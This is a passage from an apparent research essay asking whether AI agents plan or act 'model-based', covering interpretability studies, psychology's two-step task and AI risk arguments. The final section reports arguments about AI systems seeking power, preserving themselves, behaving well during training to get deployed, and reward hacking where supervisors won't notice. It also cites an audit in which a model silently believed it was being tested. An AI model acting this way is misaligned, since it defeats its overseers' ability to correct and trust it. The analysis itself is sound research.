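Random changes worked surprisingly often, so the gap between the rows matters more than the success rates. The interventions worked less well when the researchers left out the "never" marks, especially for the agent's own path, so some of the effect comes from putting squares off limits. But in the examples, the rest of the route map changed to fit the new route, as it should if the agent replans. Similar interventions also let the agent solve corridor levels without the extra time.

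The agent seems to store its plan as what it will do at each place, not as a list of moves, and the order of the moves follows from the route. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict which move the agent would make one to ten steps later, and the probes did only a little better on the agent's memory than on the raw board.

The Sokoban agent therefore plans, even though its training was model-free. It isn't model-based under the explicit-model definition, since nobody can point to a part that takes a board and a move and returns the next board. So we can't conclude that the example agent is unable to plan just because its reinforcement learning never fitted a transition model. This doesn't show that the example agent does plan. The Sokoban network has a memory shaped like its world, and that world is small and has fixed rules. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a second game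 and in a second type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Planning without writing it down

A language model can plan in its activations, which is latent planning, or write the plan out as text. The difference matters because a transformer runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, and the last layer's result can reach the first layer again only through the token the model writes. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, carries its memory from one step to the next and can keep improving a plan while it stands still.

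In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps fit into one such run. Their task uses a star graph, a map in which several branches of equal length lead away from a central point. The network receives the list of connections and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on the way there. The two-room world is a star graph with two branches of two steps each. To get to room A, a network only has to find the connection that mentions room A and copy its other end, which it can do without looking ahead. Xu and colleagues therefore start at three steps, where nothing near the centre indicates which branch is right.

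Each network was trained on a single depth and scored only on its final answer. A network counted as succeeding at a depth if it did reliably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

| Network and conditions | Greatest depth |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off | 7 |
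| Best fine-tuned models, tested on longer branches than they trained on | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the search | 20, the most anyone tried |

Networks trained only on six steps never did better than guessing, yet some trained on shorter branches could handle eight. Discovering the method when only complete success is rewarded therefore seems harder than executing it. Xu and colleagues mention earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps because their training mixed short problems with long ones.

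Other kinds of training can also add latent lookahead. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a transformer feed its own activations back into its context several times before it chose a token, and trained those activations to predict the tokens that came next. Accuracy rose from 78% to 93.5% on 4-by-4 Sudoku, but only from 18.5% to 21.5% on mazes. This loop lets the model reuse its results without first turning them into text, but the example agent doesn't have one.

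GPT-5.4's seven steps are not a ceiling for current models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. We also can't translate seven steps along a branch into a number of tool calls. Star graphs are designed without the hints that often make lookahead unnecessary in real tasks.

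### Information present and information used

Star graphs measure whether a network succeeds at a task. To find out whether the network represents a particular plan, researchers have to find that representation and change it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose two requirements for latent planning. A representation of a later word must cause the network to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

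The researchers' simplest test is a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", the network must have already selected the next word. Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always wrote "a". The researchers also found features, patterns of activation that stand for one concept, for "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying the features' strength by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

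Planning a whole line of verse was harder. The researchers gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet, and the largest model found a rhyme for it about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the second line ended with the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not prepare for it, since the models were just as likely to reach it from the words they had originally written. The models were planning forward to a rhyme but, for the most part, not working backward from it to choose the words before it. Earlier work at Anthropic had found both kinds of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a feature for "rabbit" shaped the line that led up to the word.

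In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used the same task to separate the information a network contains from the information it uses. They studied models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the second line's rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then swapped those activations for ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of completions, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. The swap had almost no effect in any other model, even though the probes worked well on the larger ones. The other models kept attending to the last word of the first line, and swapping the activations there did change the rhyme. Llama-3.1-70B was one of them, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

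The facts about blocks and packages that probes found in fine-tuned planners may likewise have no effect on what those networks do next.

Even the positive results do not meet all three conditions from Bush and colleagues. A network that selects "accountant" and therefore writes "an" has a target and prepares for it, but it need not have compared the consequences of "accountant" with those of any other word. In a star graph, a network can trace the single path back from the target, and attention patterns in the small transformer suggest that it does. This is multi-step lookahead, but it involves no ranking of alternatives. None of these studies tests whether a language model evaluates alternative plans in its activations, the condition that best distinguishes planning from only representing what comes later in a sentence.

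Hanna and Ameisen give a reason to expect more latent planning in agents. During pretraining, the network always continues from the true text, so even if it would have written "a" where "an" belongs, the training data supplies the correct word. An agent trained by reinforcement has to continue from its own mistakes, which may make it learn to plan more. The example agent was trained this way, but it could also write out its reasoning. Xu and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning because it usually lets a model move its reasoning into text.

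### Written reasoning as planning

Suppose the example agent has to repair a program that fails a test. It writes that it could change the date parser and rerun the tests, but that the change would probably break the billing module, which relies on the old format. It adds that it could instead convert the date before calling the parser, which would not affect billing. It picks the conversion and makes the edit.

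The text contains two candidate sequences of actions, so the agent has formed plans. It has also evaluated them by their predicted consequences, even if its prediction about billing is wrong. Unlike a strict reading of the explicit-model definition, the planning definition doesn't require an identifiable component to have made the forecast. The remaining question is whether the agent converted the date because of what it wrote about billing.

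Much written reasoning doesn't meet this definition. An agent that writes "Now I will run the tests" has announced an action. A to-do list of five steps is a plan, but the agent hasn't evaluated it unless it also considers where the steps lead. If the agent mentions billing after it has settled on the conversion, it is justifying a choice it has already made. An agent can therefore meet this definition at one tool call and not at the next, whereas the other two definitions classify the whole system.

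The star graphs provide some evidence that written reasoning can contribute to the computation. If a network can manage only five to eight steps silently but solves twenty-step graphs when it writes out the search, it is very likely using the written steps to compute the answer. The same inference applies when an agent fails a task without its written reasoning. It is weaker for routine decisions, which the agent could make without writing anything.

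### Whether the text causes the action

Some experiments suggest that a model may decide first and reason afterward. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe on a reasoning model's activations to predict whether it would call a tool. The probe could predict this with high confidence before the model generated an answer, and in some cases before its first word of reasoning. Shifting the activations along the direction that the probe associated with the decision flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the behaviour flipped, the model's written reasoning often justified the new decision.

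An agent's decision can be predictable before the agent has made it. Anyone can predict that a chess player will recapture a queen, though the player may still check the position first. The interventions are better evidence, but they have two possible explanations. The altered activations might have determined the action directly, with the text having no effect on it, or they might have changed the reasoning, which then changed the action. At the low end of the range, the early signal also had little effect on the outcome.

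*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks how an agent's decisions form as it reasons. The agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a maze. At each step it sees a map of the maze, reasons in text, and moves one square. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of the four directions.

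In the first tenth of its reasoning, the model gave the direction it eventually took an average probability of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for an even split. By the last quarter, this had risen to 0.92. The model's preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled. So in this maze, the model had usually not decided before it began to reason.

The decision came earlier than the text suggests. In the median case, the preference stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The researchers could identify an explicit statement of the choice in 753 decisions, and in nearly all of them the preference had settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. The same rise appeared when they counted only the reasoning before the first mention of a direction as a decision, so it didn't just reflect a choice already stated in the text.

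To test how the written reasoning affects the action, Okcu and colleagues transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another. The forced choice followed the transplanted text. Editing the activations during the reasoning gave much less control over the choice. The written reasoning therefore influenced the action in this experiment, even though the model settled on a direction before stating it.

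Planning requires an agent to use its model of the environment to choose actions, and the language model in the same study sometimes failed to do this. In three cases that the researchers describe as illustrative, it correctly reported, when asked separately, that a wall blocked its chosen direction, but walked into the wall anyway. The researchers also estimated how much value each action gave up compared with the best action, given the position represented in the model's activations and the preferences inferred from its past choices. This loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Reasoning seems to bring actions closer to what the model represents, but the estimate is rough because the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of actions before reasoning and 45% after.

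The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. A model can often tell from the request itself whether to call a tool, without deliberating, but finding a route past a locked door takes several steps. If that explains the difference, written reasoning has the most influence on decisions that need it, as the star graphs also suggest. Nobody has yet tested this by varying difficulty in a single tool-using agent and measuring when its choice becomes fixed.

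### Showing planning in the example agent

A convincing test of the example agent would change the predicted consequences of one decision. In the repair task, a researcher would stop the agent just before the tool call and change only the sentence about billing, so that it predicts no harm from editing the parser and some harm from the conversion. If the agent plans with what it writes, it should now tend to edit the parser. For comparison, the researcher would make an equally large change to an irrelevant sentence, which should make no difference. This serves the same purpose as the random weights in Sokoban. The researcher would also have to force the tool call immediately, or the agent might reread the altered sentence, notice the mistake and correct it.

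If the choice doesn't change, the agent may still be planning in its activations. To show that it is, the researcher would need to find representations of the candidate edits and their predicted results, alter the predictions, and see the agent's preference between the edits shift. The Sokoban experiments come closest, but they altered the plans themselves, not a separate forecast of how good each plan was.

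On current evidence, the example agent meets the planning definition for some of its decisions, most likely difficult ones in which it writes out alternatives and their results. There is no good reason to assume that it plans when making quick, familiar tool calls. Latent planning over a few steps is also plausible, but the evidence for it comes from rhymes, grammar and small graphs, not from an agent choosing among tool calls.

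Interpretability research can already supply parts of the test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Such a tool could suggest that an agent is considering an edit it never mentions. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so a description is a hypothesis that an intervention still has to confirm. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary progress on a different tool, which reads out the concepts in a model's middle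 layers. It now more reliably finds the intermediate results that the model uses in its reasoning.

A complete account of a large network's mechanisms is much further off. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team long aimed at full understanding but has shifted toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that written reasoning may reveal less of what newer models are thinking, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

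Confirming a particular plan is therefore much easier than ruling out planning. Bush and colleagues could guess what a Sokoban plan would be made of, because the game has only squares, boxes and four directions. Even so, one of their guesses, that the agent stores its moves in order of time, was wrong. An agent that works with files, websites and people could represent its plans in terms that no researcher has thought to look for, so a search that finds nothing would be weak evidence that it has no plans.

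## Model-based as responding to changed outcomes without retraining

Under the behavioural definition, an agent is model-based if its choices adjust at once when outcomes or transitions change, without new trial and error. Researchers can apply this definition without knowing how the agent would represent a plan. The idea comes from psychology, where experimenters have long had to infer how an animal makes decisions from the choices it makes.

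### Food that has lost its value

The traditional test is outcome devaluation. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe a typical design in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenters then spoil one flavour while the animal is away from the levers, for example by pairing it with illness. They return the animal to the levers but deliver no food. If the animal now prefers the lever for the unspoiled flavour, psychologists call its behaviour goal-directed, because it must know which food each lever produces. If it presses both levers as before, they call its behaviour habitual.

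The experimenters withhold the food because an animal that tasted a spoiled pellet could learn to avoid the lever by trial and error. They use two levers because illness might make an animal press less in general, which would affect both levers equally. Animals are usually goal-directed at first, but extensive training can make them habitual.

In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan linked this distinction to reinforcement learning. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* summarizes their proposal that two systems in the brain compete. A model-based "tree" system builds a model of the task and uses it to find the best sequence of steps. A model-free "cache" system works like the Q-learning agent's table.

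People can also act from habit, even after being told about a change. *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* describes the "slips of action" task, in which participants learn which responses earn points. They then see some outcomes crossed out, which means those outcomes now lose points, but they may still make the responses that produce them. The example agent is in a similar position when its prompt announces a change.

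As Carvalho and colleagues point out, the early devaluation experiments changed only rewards, and a successor representation can also handle that kind of change. This is why the behavioural definition also includes changes in transitions.

### The two-step task

Neuroscientists also wanted a test that would give them hundreds of informative choices from each participant. The most popular is the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues published in 2011. In a common version, the participant chooses between two spaceships. Spaceship X flies to planet X 70% of the time (a common transition) and to planet Y 30% of the time (a rare transition). For spaceship Y, the percentages are reversed. On each planet, the participant trades with one of two aliens and receives either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the participant has to keep learning.

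The most informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose every option has an estimated value of 0.5. The participant takes spaceship X, lands on planet Y and gets treasure. With a learning rate of 0.5, a simple model-free learner raises the value of spaceship X to 0.75 and takes it again. A model-based learner instead raises the value of planet Y to 0.75 and recalculates both spaceships:

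spaceship X: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

spaceship Y: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It switches to spaceship Y, which is more likely to take it back to the planet where it found treasure. Researchers therefore measure how often participants repeat their first choice after each combination of events.

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, treasure | Tends to stay | Tends to stay |
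| Rare transition, treasure | Tends to stay | Tends to switch |
| Common transition, junk | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, junk | Tends to switch | Tends to stay |

People usually show a mixture of the two patterns, though they have little to gain from planning in this task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a model-free learner won a reward on 55.8% of trials and a model-based learner on 55.7%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning did not improve performance.

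### Habits that imitate planning

Akam and colleagues simplified the task so that planning would increase reward. They raised the chance of a common transition to 80% and left only one action in each second-stage state. One state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The model-based learner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials, against 59.4% for the model-free learner. But the change also made the model-free learner's choices look model-based.

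This happened partly because of how researchers analyse the choices. A learner that already strongly prefers the better option will usually choose it. It will then often see a common transition with a reward, or a rare transition without one, and choose the same option again because of its earlier preference. In the analysis, the repeated choice looks like a response to the latest transition. Akam and colleagues confirmed that researchers can correct the error by accounting for whether each choice was the better one at the time.

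A harder problem is that a learner may describe its situation differently from the experimenter. The first-stage actions here are A and B, which usually lead to states a and b respectively. Among other learners, Akam and colleagues simulated one called "reward-as-cue", which treats the start of a trial as one of four situations, depending on which state it last visited and whether it got a reward there. It learns a fixed rule for each situation by ordinary model-free learning. It chooses A after a reward in a and B after no reward in a, and the rules for b are the reverse. These rules produce the whole model-based column of the table, although the learner never predicts where an action will lead. It is a trained version of the rule "if room A was empty, go Right". Only the last trial affects its choices, so researchers can identify it by checking whether earlier trials have any influence.

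The "latent-state" learner is harder to distinguish from a model-based one. It assumes that either a or b is currently the good state, and updates the probability of each after every trial. If it starts undecided and finds a reward in a, the probability that a is the good state rises to 0.8. It allows a 2% chance that the states have since swapped, so it starts the next trial at about 0.79, and another reward in a raises this to 0.94. It then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if a is probably good. It won about as often as the model-based learner, and its choices looked very similar even when the analysis included earlier trials. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by fitting models to simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, but a person typically completes about 200.

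Akam and colleagues accept that the latent-state learner has a kind of world model, because it represents a hidden fact about which state gives rewards. They don't call it model-based because it doesn't predict the next state from an action. They suggest also reversing the transitions occasionally, so that action A usually leads to state b. A reward in state a would then no longer indicate which action to choose. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an animal experiment with this change. The change makes a habit harder to learn but not impossible. There are two possible arrangements of rewards and two of transitions, so a learner that could recognize all four combinations would again need only one fixed rule for each.

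### Model-based behaviour from model-free training

A learner can form the rich description of its situation that these habits require without a programmer supplying it. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) trained a small recurrent network, which carries activations from one step to the next. At each step, the network received its current observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. They trained it with actor-critic, a policy-gradient method that uses a learned value estimate as its baseline, so the training was model-free.

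The researchers trained the network on a two-step task for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. The common transitions had a probability of 80%. One second-stage state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these reward probabilities had a 2.5% chance of switching on each trial. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 more episodes. It showed the model-based pattern, and the result held in eight separate training runs. Since the weights could not change, the network must have used its activations to track which state was more likely to give a reward.

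*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which performance fell to chance when the reward was removed from the network's inputs. The paper also cautions, citing Akam and colleagues, that the choice pattern could have other explanations. The 2018 analyses ruled out the reward-as-cue strategy but not the latent-state one. A million practice trials with the same transitions would have given the network ample opportunity to learn a sophisticated habit.

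The researchers therefore added a more demanding test, in which the network moved through a world of 32 states with fixed transitions. In every episode they rearranged the rewards, showed the network the new arrangement, and gave it five idle steps before it could move. There were over a billion possible arrangements, far more than the network could practise. On new arrangements it performed nearly optimally, and better than both a learner with a successor representation and one that always headed for the largest reward. Its estimates of future reward also became more accurate during the idle steps, much as the Sokoban agent's plans improved while it stood still. This is much better evidence of planning than the two-step result, although the network was never tested on changed transitions.

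### Announcing a change to the example agent

The example agent also runs with fixed weights. Suppose it has learned that a certain command produces a PDF report, and that users usually want one. The prompt now includes a note that this client no longer accepts PDFs. If the agent skips the command and produces another format, it has adjusted without a failed attempt.

The prompt should mention only the outcome, and the agent should already know which command produces it. Similarly, experimenters who devalue a food leave the animal to connect the food with the lever. A prompt such as "Do not run the report command" would test only whether the agent follows instructions. To test changed transitions, the prompt could state that two familiar commands have swapped effects.

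Current agents routinely handle announcements like the one about PDFs, so the example agent is model-based under the behavioural definition for many changes it can read about. It may fail to respond to other changes, especially if the change contradicts a strong habit or the announcement is buried in a long context. Such a failure doesn't prove that the agent lacks a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than an absence of goal-directed behaviour.

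Passing this test is weaker evidence of model-based choice in a language model than in a rat. The announcement is part of the text, and the text is the state, so the agent is choosing in a different state rather than making the same choice with new values. A Q-learning agent could also pass if it had a separate table entry for "at the hub, having read that room A is empty" and had practised with such notices. Pretraining text contains many examples of people changing their plans after hearing that something has lost its value, so the agent may have learned the appropriate response to common kinds of announcement directly.

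### Two-step results for language models

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the spaceship task to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They ran 200 simulations of 20 rounds each, adding the model's choices and their results to the prompt as they went. After a rare transition, GPT-3 became less likely to choose the same spaceship again if it had found treasure, and more likely if it had found junk. This matches the model-based pattern, and Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 used a deliberate model-based approach. In the same study, however, GPT-3 gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three questions of a well-known test of deliberation and did badly on a causal reasoning task.

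*CogBench* (2024) turned the procedure into a standard score for "model-basedness". Under this score, a decision that reflects the previous trial's second-stage state and reward is a sign of model-based choice. But the reward-as-cue learner uses the same two facts, so an agent following a fixed rule could also score high.

Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million human choices to predict how people behave in experiments. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues compared Centaur on the two-step task with language models that had no such fine-tuning and received only retrieved information about how the task works. These models fitted the behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that researchers can't infer a human-like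 mechanism from human-like choices. Their comparison doesn't establish whether any of the models planned, but it suggests that a model can do fairly well on this task from a description of it.

This makes familiarity with the two-step task a serious problem. Hundreds of papers discuss it, and many state what a model-based learner does after a rare transition. Centaur's training collection, Psych-101, also contains two-step experiments. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists 91,500 trials from 306 participants in two of them. Binz and Schulz worried that GPT-3 had seen famous problems during training, and they found that it could fail when a problem was changed slightly. It solved a card puzzle but answered wrongly when the cards were reordered. Partly for this reason, they turned to tasks with randomly generated events. The randomness makes each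 sequence of rewards new, but the rule for responding to rewards stays the same.

Twenty rounds are probably too few for a model to learn a reward-as-cue habit from scratch, because it has to see the payoffs reverse several times, but it could have picked up the habit in pretraining. It is a problem if the model has already learned the correct response and doesn't have to work it out. Knowing the task's structure is acceptable, since a model-based learner needs it and experimenters usually explain it to human participants. A better test would use an unfamiliar story and a new arrangement of transitions, and would change the transitions as well as the rewards, so that the published rule sometimes gives the wrong answer.

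### What fixed weights leave open

An agent with fixed weights can still learn by trial and error, because each failure becomes part of its context. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes training language agents to do this deliberately, by exploring a new task and then using what they found. If the example agent makes five failed calls to a broken tool before it tries another, it has adapted without retraining, but its response to the broken tool does not meet the behavioural definition because it relied on trial and error.

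Such learning may resemble a standard model-free method. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when Llama 3 70B learned a task from its context, it had internal signals similar to action values and to the errors that Q-learning uses to correct them. Altering these signals changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways. Llama had been trained to predict text, so this is roughly the reverse of the 2018 experiment, in which model-free training produced model-based behaviour.

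An agent that responds correctly to an unannounced reward or a newly devalued outcome could therefore be using any of several mechanisms. If the prompt mentions only the outcome and the agent changes the right action, the agent must have some information connecting the two, which supports calling it model-based under the predictive-representation definition. The more unusual the change, the less likely a rehearsed response explains the result. But the agent might have compared the consequences of several actions or retrieved something it had worked out earlier. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found this kind of retrieval in a transformer trained to learn new planning tasks from its context. The transformer stored intermediate results in its memory of earlier steps and used them when choosing an action, a strategy that Fang could not classify as either standard model-free learning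 or model-based planning.

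## What the main risk arguments assume about models and planning

Arguments that advanced AI could escape human control usually include a step where the AI works out that money, influence or continued operation would help it achieve its goals. That step seems to require a model of the world and some kind of planning, but people who make these arguments assume quite different things about both. Some describe an agent with a separate world model, others describe a single network that plans implicitly, and one well-known set of theorems mentions neither.

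To test whether a risk argument depends on planning, we can check whether it still works for a version of the example agent that meets only the predictive-representation definition, which is the least demanding. This version's weights would encode accurate predictions about what its actions lead to, including what would happen if it copied itself to another server, but these predictions would never affect what it did. The actual example agent probably isn't like this, since it seems to plan some of its difficult decisions in writing.

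### A single network that plans toward goals

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, start from a system much like the example agent. Developers pretrain a large network by prediction and fine-tune it on a wide range of computer tasks with model-free reinforcement learning. Its weights stay fixed after deployment. The main difference is that the reward comes from a function learned from human feedback, not from a test suite. They assume the result is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive work. Lawrence Chan classed language models with model-free systems because developers train them with policy gradients. Since he co-wrote this paper, he evidently never meant that classification to rule out planning.

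The first case is a policy with separate parts, which plans with a learned transition model and scores the predicted results with a learned reward model. In an unfamiliar situation, the policy can fail by acting incompetently (capability misgeneralization) or by competently pursuing the wrong goal (goal misgeneralization). A better transition model should make capability misgeneralization less likely, but it can make goal misgeneralization worse.

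In the two-room example, suppose the developers want the agent in room B, but its reward model wrongly gives 10 to room A and 4 to room B. If its transition model also has the corridors swapped, the agent goes Right, expecting room A, and ends up in room B as the developers wanted. Once someone corrects the transition model, the agent goes Left and reaches room A every time.

A single network has no separate reward model to inspect, so Ngo and colleagues give a more general definition. A policy plans toward internally represented goals if

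- it represents outcomes, meaning high-level features of its environment that its behaviour could influence,
- it represents predictions about which high-level actions would lead to which outcomes, and
- it consistently uses these representations to choose actions that it predicts will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals.

The first two conditions amount to the predictive-representation definition, and the third adds that the agent uses its predictions. Together, the three conditions are slightly looser than the planning definition, because the agent doesn't have to put together a sequence of actions. The successor-representation agent arguably qualifies. Its visit counts indicate that Left leads to room A, and it goes Left because the reward is there. The Q-learning agent doesn't qualify, because its entry of 10 for Left represents no outcome except reward.

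The rest of the argument concerns which goals a network would learn. Ngo and colleagues expect training to reinforce goals that consistently correlate with reward, whether or not the developers intended them. Many tasks require resources, for example, so a network might come to pursue resources for their own sake. Its goals might also apply far beyond the training tasks, much as InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. A network with a broad, unintended goal would have reasons to preserve itself, gain influence and behave well during training so that people deploy it.

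If the network's predictions are idle, this argument fails at the third condition, because the network would encode the fact that money is useful but never act on it. Ngo and colleagues' discussion of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward by exploiting flaws in how people assign it, still applies. They note that a policy could do this selectively, misbehaving only where supervisors won't notice, without necessarily planning. It only has to detect that training rewards different behaviour in different situations. A habit can do that, much as the reward-as-cue learner in the two-step task learned a separate rule for each situation.

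A sceptic could point out that some of the paper's main evidence supports only the first condition. Researchers found a neuron in a game-playing agent that became active when an opponent took the agent's flag, and they found human chess concepts in AlphaZero. But an agent can represent a stolen flag without planning to get it back. Ngo and colleagues call the extent of implicit planning an important open question. They argue that planning is an efficient way to use limited data, especially on long tasks, so developers will build networks capable of it and training will push those networks toward it. The Sokoban agent, which learned to plan from model-free training, makes this argument more convincing. The "consistently" requirement is harder to meet, because an agent that plans its difficult decisions and handles the rest by habit might pursue a goal in one task and show no sign of it in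 another.

### Planning that is close enough to predict from

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues from six premises to an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith put the probability at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. The first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They engage in agentic planning, meaning that they pursue objectives by making and executing plans based on models of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

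This requirement is looser than the explicit-model definition, though it may sound similar. Carlsmith's standard case is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, who uses a model of what causes what to choose actions with good outcomes. An AI system can run any algorithm, as long as what it does is close enough to this kind of planning that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans this way. It doesn't have to have an explicit objective function, learn after deployment, or plan all the time. Carlsmith counts MuZero and AlphaZero as agentic planners, excludes thermostats, and leaves open whether a system like GPT-3 could be one.

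The standard falls between the planning definition and the behavioural one. Like the behavioural definition, it depends on what we can expect the system to do, but a habit that imitates planning in one task won't meet it for long. Someone who mistook the reward-as-cue learner for a planner would predict its choices correctly only until the experimenters reversed the transitions. Fewer habits can meet the standard as the predictions have to hold in a wider range of unfamiliar situations.

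Carlsmith explicitly excludes predictions that a system doesn't use in planning. A strategically aware system could say what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could, and would use that knowledge in making its plans. A language model that writes an excellent business plan in response to a prompt isn't doing agentic planning unless it chose that output to promote an objective. The example agent does plan agentically, at least for one decision, when it forecasts that an edit will break the billing module and picks another edit for that reason. But the forecast is about billing, so we can't infer anything from it about strategic awareness.

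*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists its own claims alongside Carlsmith's premises. One is that some systems will have situational awareness, meaning they will know that they are AIs and whether they are in training or deployed. A stored representation of these facts could be enough for that. Another is that some misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals, which again requires a system to act on what it knows.

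Even a capable planner might never consider seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity only to town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. The AI might plan strategically toward this mistaken objective but never consider hacking into other computers to achieve it, perhaps because training had discouraged such thoughts. Carlsmith agrees that it would be great news if such systems were easy to train, but doubts that they are, because the planner would have to keep skipping over useful options that it was in a position to recognize. This argument is strongest for an agent that searches widely. An agent that writes out two or three possible edits and compares them skips nearly all possible plans anyway, without having learned to avoid any of them.

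Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument that doesn't mention planning. Suppose a system's behaviour promotes a certain outcome across many complex circumstances, and we should expect this to continue in a new one. If seeking power there would promote the outcome, we should expect the system to seek power. An agent that doesn't use its predictions to choose actions could satisfy these premises. But as Carlsmith says, the argument depends heavily on the expectation that the behaviour will carry over, and that expectation is weaker if training rewarded the outcome only when nobody saw the system seeking power. It is also hard to see how a habit would produce a useful action the system had never practised. Predicting consequences is the obvious way to find such an action, and Carlsmith thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on something like planning.

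### Search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter premise about a network's internal workings. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. Useful behaviour alone doesn't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

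Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that score well. If it produces a network that also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below"). The objective inside the network may differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn the objective of reaching doors or of reaching red things, and its developers couldn't tell which until the agent encountered a blue door.

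This premise is stricter than the planning definition, which doesn't require an explicitly represented objective. It also differs from the explicit-model definition, because the search may be spread through a network's activations with no identifiable transition model. The training algorithm doesn't determine whether an agent meets the premise. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if DQN, a model-free method, could produce an agent that played chess well, the agent would plausibly have had to learn something like a tree search.

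They use a simple model to explain why training might favour search. Let P be the total optimization in training, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. The environment contains N kinds of situation, and each needs a different policy. Finding a network that can do x bits of its own searching costs f(x) bits, and training divides the remainder among the N situations. Each situation therefore gets

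(P − f(x)) / N + x

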